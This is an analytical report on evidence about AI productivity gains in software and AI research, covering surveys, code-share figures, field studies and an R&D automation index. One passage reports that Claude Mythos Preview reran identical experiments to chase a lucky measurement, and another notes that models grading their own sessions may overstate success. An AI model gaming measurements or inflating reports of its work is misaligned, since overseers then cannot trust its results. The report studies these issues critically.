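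Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects with recorded working times. Claude saw only the tasks' titles and descriptions. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. The correlations between the logarithms of the estimated and actual times were 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, and it overestimated more often overall. The test covered only software tasks and only the time they took without AI. Tamkin and McCrory had no real-world data to check the estimated time savings, and the conversations don't show how long people later spent correcting or finishing the work.

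Moderate errors could make a large difference to the estimated saving. Suppose Claude estimates that a task takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it, a saving of 80%. If the task would have taken only 45 minutes without AI, and the user spent another 20 minutes checking the answer, the true saving would be about 16%. According to the analysis, trials have generally found smaller savings, and unrecorded work or older models might explain the difference.

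Tamkin and McCrory calculated from these savings that current models could raise annual US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points for a decade if everyone adopted them. They used Hulten's theorem, an approximation that multiplies each task's share of the economy by the logarithm of its speedup and adds up the results. METR summarizes the calculation as 0.11 × ln 5, or a total gain of about 17%, where 5 is the speedup and 0.11 reflects that the tasks people regularly used Claude for account for about 11% of wages.

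METR thinks this is probably too high. The calculation applies the savings from particular conversations to whole categories of work in a US government list of occupational tasks, such as preparing memos and other documents. Suppose an office worker used to spend four hours a week writing memos that AI can't help with because they require confidential knowledge and careful judgment. The worker now spends three hours on those and one hour using Claude to write routine summaries that nobody needed before. Because the summaries take 80% less time than they would by hand, the calculation treats all four hours of work as five times as fast, even though AI hasn't sped up any of the old work. People also tend to use Claude for the tasks where it saves the most time, a problem Anthropic itself had mentioned.

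According to *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*, a blog post by the vendor gend.co, Anthropic later reduced its estimate from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points to account for how reliably Claude completes tasks. That adjustment accounts for failed work, but it would not remove the error from successful work that people would never have done without AI.

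## Company figures on code written by AI at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google have also published figures about their own engineers. Anthropic's range from a 50% gain in August 2025, estimated by staff, to an eightfold gain in the second quarter of 2026, based on a count of lines of code. Because the methods differ, the figures don't form a single trend.

| Date | Figure | What Anthropic measured |
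|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 50% more | Average productivity gain reported by 132 engineers and researchers |
| 2025 | 67% more | Merged pull requests per engineer per day, after its engineers adopted Claude Code |
| March 2026 | About 4 times | Median estimate by 130 research staff of their output with Claude Mythos Preview, relative to having no AI |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Share of merged lines that Anthropic could attribute to Claude |
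| April–June 2026 | 8 times | Lines merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 |

### The August 2025 survey

Anthropic (2025) surveyed its staff when Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were its most capable models. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain.

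The 50% average is imprecise. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered five bands for gains of up to 100%, a sixth for larger gains, and a single answer for getting less done. To calculate an average, Anthropic must have assigned a number to each band. About 14% of respondents reported gains above 100%. If Anthropic counted each of them as 110% when they meant 300%, the average would be about 27 percentage points too low. Someone who got half as much done with Claude also had to give the same answer as someone who got 5% less done.

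Of the 132 responses, 68 came from posts on internal message channels and 64 from direct messages to 207 people on 20 teams. Anthropic acknowledged that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to answer. The survey wasn't anonymous (the first question asked for respondents' names), so some employees may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product.

For almost every kind of coding task, people reported spending slightly less time on it overall and getting considerably more of it done. Some spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, usually because they had to debug its code or work to understand it.

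Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise, which the questionnaire defined as work that nobody would have done. As a rough example, someone who used to complete 100 units of work might now complete 150. If 59% of those 150 units involve Claude, and 27% of the Claude-assisted units would not have happened otherwise, about 24 units are new work. Somebody would have done the other 126 anyway, so new work makes up about half of the 50-unit gain. This estimate is only approximate because it treats shares of work as shares of output, and both percentages came from bands 20 points wide.

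Some of the extra work, such as tests and documentation, was probably valuable. But staff also mentioned interactive data dashboards, which METR gives as an example of work that AI speeds up but that doesn't add much value.

Anthropic thought the 67% rise in merged pull requests roughly supported the survey. The comparison covers the periods before and after its engineers adopted Claude Code, so other changes at the company could have contributed. The mix of work may also have changed. Anthropic classified 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as fixes for minor annoyances that people say they would usually have put off, and these can inflate the number of pull requests.

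Anthropic also analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Over those six months, the average number of consecutive actions Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, so staff were evidently delegating more. But Anthropic sampled the transcripts in proportion to use, so they can't show whether people completed more work overall.

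Anthropic argued that METR's first trial might not apply to its own staff, who say they avoid giving Claude the kinds of task on which METR thought AI had slowed people down. This is plausible, but METR's developers were also free not to use AI, and they still used it on tasks where it slowed them down. Anthropic's engineers did have better models, and probably more practice using AI.

### The fourfold estimate

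In March 2026, Anthropic asked research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This wording comes closest to measuring uplift on old tasks, but the answers may still include new ones, because someone on the same project can run experiments they would never have bothered to code by hand. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than reported, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question included.

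Wording explains only part of the change from 50% to fourfold. In August 2025, 14% of respondents said Claude had more than doubled their productivity, while in March 2026 the median respondent said it had quadrupled. The second group came only from research teams, so some of the difference could be due to who answered. Between these two surveys, 16 staff were surveyed for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (a report on a model's capabilities and risks). Their estimates of the gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%.

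The system card for Mythos Preview also describes a staff survey, apparently the March poll. Anthropic reported a wide range of answers with a geometric mean of about 4. The geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of *n* answers, and very large answers affect it less than they affect an ordinary average. The median is also about 4, so a few enormous claims probably don't explain the result. Neither statistic would correct an error that most respondents made.

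It is also unclear what the fourfold gain means for the company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests it could mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to have no AI but get four hours of work from its technical staff for every hour they work now, including meetings, planning and everything else they do. The post's author thought a gain of this size very unlikely, and guessed with low confidence that the true factor was about 1.55.

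Anthropic has some evidence that its employees' first impressions of a model are too favourable. For the Mythos Preview system card, it asked 18 people whether the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One said yes, and four others thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that fewer people would give these answers after discussing the question with it, as had happened with the previous model.

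In the first weeks of internal use, several people also claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was real but smaller or of a different kind than claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic checked only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that people had underrated. The claims were about who deserved credit for a result, and people may judge time saved more accurately. Still, this evidence is more relevant to the poll than METR's trial because it concerns the same company and the same model.

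### Eight times as many lines

The counts of merged code don't depend on anyone's guess about how much they would get done without AI. According to Anthropic, the number of lines of code its engineers merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code itself, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines. The timing makes it very likely that AI caused most of the increase.

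The baseline varies slightly within Anthropic's article. The introduction compares engineers' current output with their output from 2021 to 2025, while the detailed account compares it with 2024. The 2024 baseline makes more sense because output was already rising in 2025, and including that year would raise the baseline.

The eightfold increase is hard to reconcile with the share of code attributed to Claude. If an engineer's output was 1 in 2024, it is now 8. If Claude wrote at least 80% of that, up to 1.6 is not attributed to Claude. Before Claude Code, Claude's share was in the low single digits, so nearly all of the original 1 was unattributed. Taken literally, these figures mean that engineers could be producing about 60% more code without Claude than they did before Claude Code. This is hard to believe at a company where one employee said in May that they hadn't written any code for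 about five months.

Anthropic's footnote on the 80% figure gives two likely reasons. The company's system for attributing code misses some of Claude's lines, which are then counted in the remainder. The remainder also includes auto-generated code and other material that no person wrote by hand, and this may grow with the rest of the codebase. If people now type half as much code as in 2024, for example, they account for 0.5 of the 1.6, and the other 1.1 is auto-generated material or code by Claude that the system missed. Handwritten code would then be about 6% of the total.

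The true remainder could also be smaller than 1.6, since Anthropic said only that the share was over 80%. If the share were 87.5%, the remainder would be 1. The two figures may also cover different code, because the share is for all merged code as of May, while the eightfold increase is for a typical engineer over a quarter.

Anthropic's leaders have publicly said that AI writes a higher share of the company's code, 90% or more, when scripts and experimental code that never enters the shared codebase are included. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* uses that figure in its headline but also gives the lower share for merged code.

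### Why an 80% share doesn't mean a fivefold speedup

An 80% share implies a fivefold speedup only if AI-written lines take no human time. In practice, someone has to describe the task, wait, review the result and correct it. Let *r* be the human time that an AI-written line takes, divided by the time a handwritten line takes. If the same number of lines is needed either way, an 80% share gives:

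speedup in coding = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8*r*)

| Human time for an AI-written line, relative to a handwritten one | Speedup in coding |
|---|---|
| None | 5 times |
| One quarter | 2.5 times |
| One half | 1.67 times |
| The same | None |
| One quarter more | 0.83 times |

Under these assumptions, an 80% share could therefore give at most a fivefold speedup. The same share is also compatible with a slowdown as large as the one METR measured in 2025, because the share doesn't determine *r*. In August 2025, more than half of Anthropic's survey respondents said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to Claude, so they were presumably still spending a good deal of time supervising it.

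The maximum speedup is lower if AI uses more lines than a person would to do the same job. Suppose the 80 AI-written lines in every 100 do what a person would have done in 40. Without AI, a person would have written 60 lines instead of 20, so even if the AI-written lines took no human time, the speedup would be 60 ÷ 20, or three times.

Anthropic's eightfold figure has the same weakness. If engineers merge eight times as many lines and produce four times as much useful output, the number of lines per unit of output has doubled. The poll covered research staff and the line count covered engineers, so the two figures don't measure how much longer the code has become. But more lines per unit of output is one way both figures could be roughly right.

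Many of the additional lines of code are for work that would otherwise have waited. In April 2026, for example, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That may be a fair estimate of the unaided time but, as with METR's Cadillac tasks, it isn't a good measure of value. The value could still be large, depending on how much the errors were costing the company.

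Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagreed. If they are right, some of the lines merged during the rise were worse than the lines they are compared with. Human review has become a bottleneck. Engineers can merge more code only if colleagues review it faster or less thoroughly, or if software does some of the reviewing. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change. According to a retrospective test, these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service.

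Anthropic cites another internal measure, the share of Claude Code sessions that succeed, as evidence that the code works. For the most open-ended tasks, this share reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude judges the sessions, and counts one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. As in METR's transcript study, the model may be too quick to assume success, so the 76% might be too high. That error would explain such a large increase only if it had also grown a great deal.

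A model can write most of the code and still be less capable than the engineers who direct it. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic judged the model to be well below the company's engineers at automated AI research and development.

### Google's 10% estimate

Google's share of AI-written code has risen similarly. In October 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that AI generated more than 25% of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google put the share at about 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026.

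Pichai also told the podcaster Lex Fridman in June 2025 that AI had increased Google's engineering speed by about 10%. AI was presumably writing between 25% and 50% of Google's code at the time. Dividing 1 by the share written by humans would give a speedup of 1.33 to 2 times, far above Pichai's estimate.

His estimate makes more sense given how engineers spend their time. The average developer in *EngThrive* spends 15% of the day writing new code. If Google's engineers do the same, an AI that instantly wrote between a quarter and half of that code would save them 3.75% to 7.5% of the day, a speedup of 4% to 8%. To reach 10%, AI would have to save only a little more time on testing, debugging or searching.

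The estimate also fits Google's 2024 randomized trial, in which engineers using AI finished a coding task in an estimated 21% less time. If AI saved that much time on 43% of an engineer's work and none on the rest, the overall speedup would be 10%.

Google sells AI coding tools, so Pichai had little reason to understate the speedup, which makes his low estimate somewhat more credible than a high one would be. But outsiders can't tell how well Google accounted for changes in staff or tasks without seeing its method. The estimate also predates most of the growth in coding agents. Applying the same calculation to the 75% share gives a speedup of about 13% from writing code alone. Google's actual gain in 2026 could be much larger, because agents also test and debug.

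In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that coding models sped up work at the company by perhaps 15% to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier, in August 2025. Anthropic staff surveyed that August reported a much larger average gain of 50%.

Both could be right, because speeding up some tasks doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Engineers may have to wait for reviews, decisions or computing power, and some of their extra output may hardly affect the next model. Anthropic estimated that the fourfold gain reported for Mythos Preview would less than double the company's overall rate of progress. Amodei's figures are rough guesses too, and he gave them in conversation.

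### Amodei's forecast about AI-written code

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. By September 2025, the 90% prediction had arguably come true at Anthropic if scripts and experiments are counted, but that autumn Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote only around 50% of the company's merged code. Google's share was also about 50%. Both companies build AI models and adopted coding tools early, so the share across all software was presumably lower.

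The second deadline was March 2026. Google's AI-written share was 75% in April, and in May Anthropic could attribute somewhat more than 80% of its merged code to Claude. Neither figure is "essentially all", although Anthropic's staff may have written much less by hand than the roughly 20% not attributed to Claude.

Amodei's prediction was wrong about code in general, but for the companies that use these tools most, it was wrong mainly about the timing. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits until February 2025, a month before he made the prediction. A forecast that the share would stay below half for years would have been further off.

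### The companies' incentives and what only they can see

Anthropic sells Claude to software developers, so its report that its own engineers merge eight times as much code also advertises its product. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* notes that Anthropic promotes Claude as a productivity tool while warning that the same trend might require a global emergency brake, and does not settle whether this is transparency or positioning.

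These interests probably affect which figures and examples Anthropic publishes more than they affect the counts themselves. Its article describes how Claude took about two hours to find the cause of crashes that would normally have taken two to three days to resolve. One case doesn't show how often Claude saves that much time, and a company promoting its product has good reason to choose an impressive example.

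Anthropic has also published embarrassing examples. After one optimization task, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. It described this in its notes as "Pure grind". Counting only the experiments would have made the session look extremely productive.

The company's incentives also differ between publications. In a system card, evidence that AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research would mean that the model had reached one of the company's risk thresholds, so a low estimate is more convenient there. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic argues that the model falls short of this threshold, yet it reports the same roughly fourfold gain that it later gave in its article on AI building itself. This is a modest reason to think Anthropic didn't adjust the poll result to suit its audience, though the employees' answers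 may still be inaccurate.

Anthropic and Google also have information that outsiders lack, including the full history of their code and the date each team received each tool. They can ask an engineer what a change was for, and their staff often use models months before anyone else can. Epoch AI had to infer working days from public timestamps in its study of Codex, while a company can check its own records. Dismissing company figures because of their source would mean ignoring some of the only data on how the newest models affect work at the companies that build them.

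This kind of access is most useful for counting completed work, so Anthropic can be reasonably confident that its engineers merge eight times as many lines of code. The rising share of AI-written code at Google also makes Anthropic's share easier to believe. But even full access doesn't show how long the work would have taken without AI, so the fourfold figure still relies on staff guesses.

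## Field studies from code written to software released

Anthropic's and Google's figures cover only code that engineers write or merge. Field studies have also followed code through review and release and, in one case, after the software reached users. None of the four discussed here randomly assigned AI tools, so they are weaker evidence of AI's effects than randomized trials. But they record ordinary work over months or years, including effects on colleagues that a trial of two-hour tasks would miss.

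### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

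Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. From July 2025 to April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold.

To separate AI's effect from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after each started using AI, and adjusted for the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. For example, if an adopter's output rose by 50% while these coworkers' output rose by 20%, the estimated effect of AI would be a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25.

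By this method, AI had raised a typical developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Only about 12% came when people first adopted AI, and the rest built up as they used it more.

The size of this effect is quite uncertain. Averaged over the months after adoption, the estimated increase is 42% in the simplest model and 22% after adjusting for calendar month. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who haven't adopted yet, give 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that the stricter methods understate an effect that grows with use. They may be right, but productive people also accumulate more AI-written code, so their high output could explain some of the apparent benefit of heavy use.

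Adopters' output was flat before they started using AI, which makes it less likely that they were already speeding up. But without random assignment, a developer who started using AI in the same month they moved to an easier project would look just like one whom AI had sped up.

He and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for the industry, because the company set no limit on AI spending, encouraged experimentation and had many new code repositories. AI adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the true effect could be zero. This fits METR's finding of a slowdown on mature projects, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology. The upper bound applies to the tools of that period, and better tools could exceed it.

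Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Developers also produced more new features and bug fixes, but He and colleagues couldn't measure what the added code was worth or tell whether AI had introduced the bugs they fixed.

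### How review became the bottleneck

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, partly because more developers were contributing. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
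| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The shares don't show how much the totals changed. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 by the end. People wrote comments on roughly 39 of the original 100 and 65 of the later 310. That is an increase of about two thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. Each reviewer was apparently doing about as much careful reviewing as before, and the company handled the rest with quick approvals and software.

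An invented example shows why faster writing leads to this. A team has 200 hours a week to write and review code. Each pull request takes four hours to write and one to review, so the team completes 40 a week, using 160 hours for writing and 40 for reviewing. AI then halves the writing time.

If everyone keeps the same schedule, the team writes 80 pull requests a week, twice as many as before, but can still review only 40, so the number merged doesn't change. After a month, about 160 are waiting, and a new one will take four weeks to reach a reviewer.

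The team can fix this by moving time from writing to reviewing. Each pull request now takes three hours in total, so the team completes about 67 a week, 1.67 times as many as before. If AI-written code takes half an hour longer to review, the team completes about 57, or 1.43 times as many. Even if writing took no time, an hour of review for each pull request would limit the team to 200 a week, five times the original number.

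To merge all 80 pull requests without moving time from other work to review, reviewers would have to spend 30 minutes on each instead of an hour. The number merged would double as planned, but the count would not show that reviewers were checking each one less carefully. The team could also let software approve some of the changes. The company in He and colleagues' study did this as part of its response to the review bottleneck, which Anthropic has also reported.

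Some direct evidence points to a queue at the company. AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Before the rapid increase in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. This threshold rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still around 73 in 2026. Average speeds across the company recovered mainly because more work bypassed careful review.

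Thinner review didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that reversed earlier changes didn't rise. But a high merge rate is weaker evidence of quality when approval has become easier, and developers reverse a change only if somebody notices the problem. These measures could detect a sudden rise in broken code, but would probably miss working code that is hard to maintain or a gradual decline in how well staff understand the code.

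### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found much larger gains in coding activity than in releases, the packaged versions of software that projects publish. They combined public records with confidential Microsoft data on who used which GitHub Copilot features. They also looked for traces of other tools in public code, such as the configuration file that Claude Code reads.

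The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. Using the previous year avoids comparing adopters with people who were also using AI without the researchers' knowledge. They then compared how the two developers' output changed, relying mostly on weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimentation had passed.

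| Outcome | Change with autocomplete, 2022 | Change with interactive agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The published headline figures are a 180% increase in commits and a 30% increase in releases. The commit figure adds the effects of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, the last of which contributed another 34%. The release figure adds only the effects of autocomplete and interactive agents, because autonomous agents couldn't publish releases themselves. Both figures combine results from different groups of developers in different years, so no single group experienced either increase.

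Demirer and colleagues calculated the 180% by averaging each person's percentage change in commits, so it isn't the increase in total commits. Someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. Interactive agents increased commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active quarter. Weighting the four quarters by how much they produced before adoption lowers the estimate from 109% to a rough 70% increase in total commits.

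People may adopt a tool because they are about to start a busy project, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To reduce this bias, the researchers required the matched developers to have opened a pull request on the corresponding day, so both groups were busy at the start. They also applied the method to Docker, a packaging tool that doesn't use AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. Some of that increase could be a real benefit of Docker, but even if it were all bias, a bias of that size would leave most of the 109% estimated for interactive agents.

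Demirer and colleagues see their autocomplete results as consistent with the randomized field experiments at Microsoft and elsewhere. However, pull requests rose more than commits in those experiments (26% versus 14%) and less than commits in their own study (11% versus 36%). The experiments were imprecise enough that this difference could be due to chance, but they don't confirm that autocomplete's effect shrinks between commits and pull requests.

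### Why the gains shrink

Some of the drop after the first stage probably comes from AI writing longer code than a person would, which raises the number of lines much more than the number of commits or releases.

At the next stages, someone has to decide which changes belong together, check that they work and explain them to reviewers. Tools that do more of this work have larger effects later in the process. Autonomous agents, which open pull requests themselves, increased pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%.

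Releasing software requires work beyond writing code, such as testing and deciding whether the software is ready. It also takes time, and the effect on releases grew gradually after adoption, so a longer study might find a larger effect. Releases vary in size, so a project that publishes every month could put twice as many features in each version without releasing more often.

The comparison between stages also involves different groups of developers. Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had published at least one in the weeks before adoption, about 12% of the agent users in the commit analysis. These developers may have been more established and gained less from AI, and the analysis leaves out anyone whose first release came after adoption. However, the researchers found that the effects shrink from stage to stage at all levels of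 earlier activity, so differences in activity alone can't explain the pattern.

Their preferred explanation is that human work at each later stage limits the gain. They describe this with an equation in which *G* is the factor by which AI raises output at one stage and *G*′ is the resulting factor at the next:

*G*′ = [*θG*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*θ* measures how much a stage depends on the output of the one before it, and *σ* measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. The autocomplete data fit best with *θ* at about 0.75 and *σ* at about 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. A low *σ* means extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that has to follow.

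With autocomplete, developers changed 3.28 times as many lines. From this, the equation gives 1.54 times as many files, then 1.30 times as many commits, 1.19 times as many pull requests, 1.13 times as many repositories and 1.09 times as many releases. According to the model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases only to about 1.095 times, so autocomplete had already delivered almost all the extra releases that faster code-writing could produce by itself. Interactive agents increased releases by 20%, so they presumably help with later stages too.

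This usefully illustrates a bottleneck but is weak evidence for the exact limit. The researchers fitted two values to five results and assumed that every stage works the same way. They also held human effort at each stage constant, whereas real developers can use the time they save to do more review or testing, as the invented team did.

### More apps but no more use

Because more releases are valuable only if people benefit from the software, Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four marketplaces. Apple's App Store added between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions in the Chrome Web Store rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New applications on Google Play recovered modestly from a long decline, while those on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

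Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in the Google Play, Chrome or Apple stores. Use was measured by downloads for Google Play and Chrome, and by user ratings for Apple, whose downloads aren't directly observable. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

These marketplace-wide trends have no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence about AI than the developer data. The timing makes it plausible that AI contributed to the increase in apps. Use may not have risen because the added apps aren't very good, or because people have limited attention and can't find them, but the researchers couldn't tell which. They also excluded apps from the largest technology companies and had no data on software that businesses use internally. Improvements to existing apps would not count as new apps, though they might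 provide much of the value.

### What developers perceive and what logs record

Two other studies compared developers' opinions with records of their work. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 62 developers and separately analysed logs from 800 devices running code editors made by JetBrains, where several of the researchers worked. Half of the devices had regularly used the company's AI assistant from April to October 2024, and half had never used it. The table compares the survey answers with monthly trends in the logs over two years.

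| | Survey: change since using AI | Logs: AI users | Logs: non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity (characters typed) | 82% say it rose | 587 more each month | 75 more each month |
| Code quality (debugging sessions) | 48% say it rose | No clear trend | 0.46 fewer each month |
| Editing (deletions) | 44% say it rose, 50% no change | 102 more each month | 7.6 more each month |
| Use of outside code (pastes from elsewhere) | 37% say it rose, 19% say it fell | 1 more each month | 0.4 more each month |
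| Switching between tasks (returns to the editor) | 26% say it rose, 21% say it fell | 6.4 more each month | 7.6 fewer each month |

The survey answers and the logs agree most on productivity, if typing more counts as being more productive. They differ most on task switching: respondents' answers were almost evenly balanced, but in the logs, switching moved in opposite directions for AI users and non-users. Half the respondents reported no change in how often they edited code, while AI users' deletions grew much faster than non-users'. People may notice that they are producing more without noticing how much they delete or how often they leave the editor.

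This comparison can't show that any particular person was wrong, because the survey and the logs came from different people. The "non-users" may also have used ChatGPT or another company's assistant. Characters typed are an especially poor measure of time saved, since a developer who lets AI write the code might type less. The logs cover two years of normal work, which no trial in this field has done, but they end before coding agents became common.

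*Intuition to Evidence* (Kumar, Khare and colleagues, 2025) uses opinions and logs from the same company, 1mg, where the authors worked. They studied 300 engineers who used an internal AI tool to write and review code. Satisfaction with the review features was 85%, and 93% of engineers wanted to keep using the tool. The time to review a pull request fell by 31.8% between the first and second six months of the study, and the amount of code the company shipped rose by 28%.

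Opinions and records both look favourable, but satisfaction doesn't measure time saved. Use also fell short of the stated wish to continue, with the share of active users falling from 83% in the sixth month to a stable 60%. The AI reviewer was already running during the first six months of the before-and-after comparison, so the fall in review time can't be its full effect. The fall may reflect the code-writing tool introduced in March 2025 or other changes at the company.

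The shorter reviews at 1mg and the longer ones that He and colleagues found for AI-labelled code can both be true, because 1mg compared all pull requests across two periods, while He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others from the same month. A company could speed up reviewing overall while AI-written changes still took longer to review than the rest.

### Are companies still adapting?

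One possible explanation for the disappointing release figures is that companies have not yet reorganized around AI. Demirer and colleagues compare this to the period from the 1970s to the 1990s, when spending on computers raised productivity only after firms also changed how people worked. In their study, developers doubled their earlier output only after about nine months of using AI, in a model that doesn't adjust for calendar month. In comments to MIT Sloan, he advised companies to look for places where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help.

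A delayed gain could also come from better models, which is the explanation Demirer and colleagues favour for coding agents. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The effect didn't grow in this way among early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same during the study period. Another study, by He and colleagues, couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of experience. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real release dates.

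To find out, researchers could follow teams for a year or two while some keep the same model and others receive each new one. If adaptation matters, output should keep rising even for teams whose model stays fixed. The researchers would also need to record when each team changes how it reviews and tests code, ideally with the order of those changes randomized across teams. If review and testing are the bottleneck, releases and use of new features should catch up with pull requests where the process has changed. The researchers would also need records of defects and outages, because a team can speed up review by checking less.

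## Speedups claimed and measured in research work

AI researchers write code, but they also choose questions, design experiments, wait for training runs and interpret the results. A fast result may still be wrong or useless. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on how much AI research work their models do.

### How much of its research Claude "leads"

On 17 September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, which sorts the company's AI research and development by how much of it AI does. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

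The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. The shares in this table follow from the figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

| Level | What AI does | Share of work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing at AL0, limited help above that | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
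| AL5, fully autonomous | Everything from finding a problem to deploying the solution | None |

"Leads" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a person still supplies the prompt and supervises. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff similarly told METR, during its assessment of the company, that research was advancing mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions.

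Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model that reads these records will miss work that people didn't write down, such as a conversation in which two researchers worked out what to ask for. It may also overstate agents' success, as in METR's study of coding transcripts. These errors could explain much of the rise only if they grew over time, which is possible because agents leave more written traces than people do.

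The share of work led by AI can also rise without anyone handing over their old work. Suppose a team used to complete 100 pieces of work a month, none of them led by AI. It still does those 100 in the same way, but also has agents complete 35 small analyses that nobody would have done before. AI then leads 35 of 135 pieces, or 26%. This is task substitution, and the value of the extra analyses could be anything from negligible to large.

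In Bloomberg's report on the index, Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called it the "clearest indication yet" that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index doesn't measure speed. Let *a* be the human time that AL4 work takes, as a fraction of the time it would take without AI, and *b* the same fraction for AL3 work. If the percentages are shares of unaided working time, and AI saves no time on the remaining tenth, then:

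speedup = 1 ÷ (0.26*a* + 0.64*b* + 0.10)

| Human time still needed for AL4 work | Human time still needed for AL3 work | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2.24 times |
| 25% | 75% | 1.55 times |
| 50% | 100% | 1.15 times |

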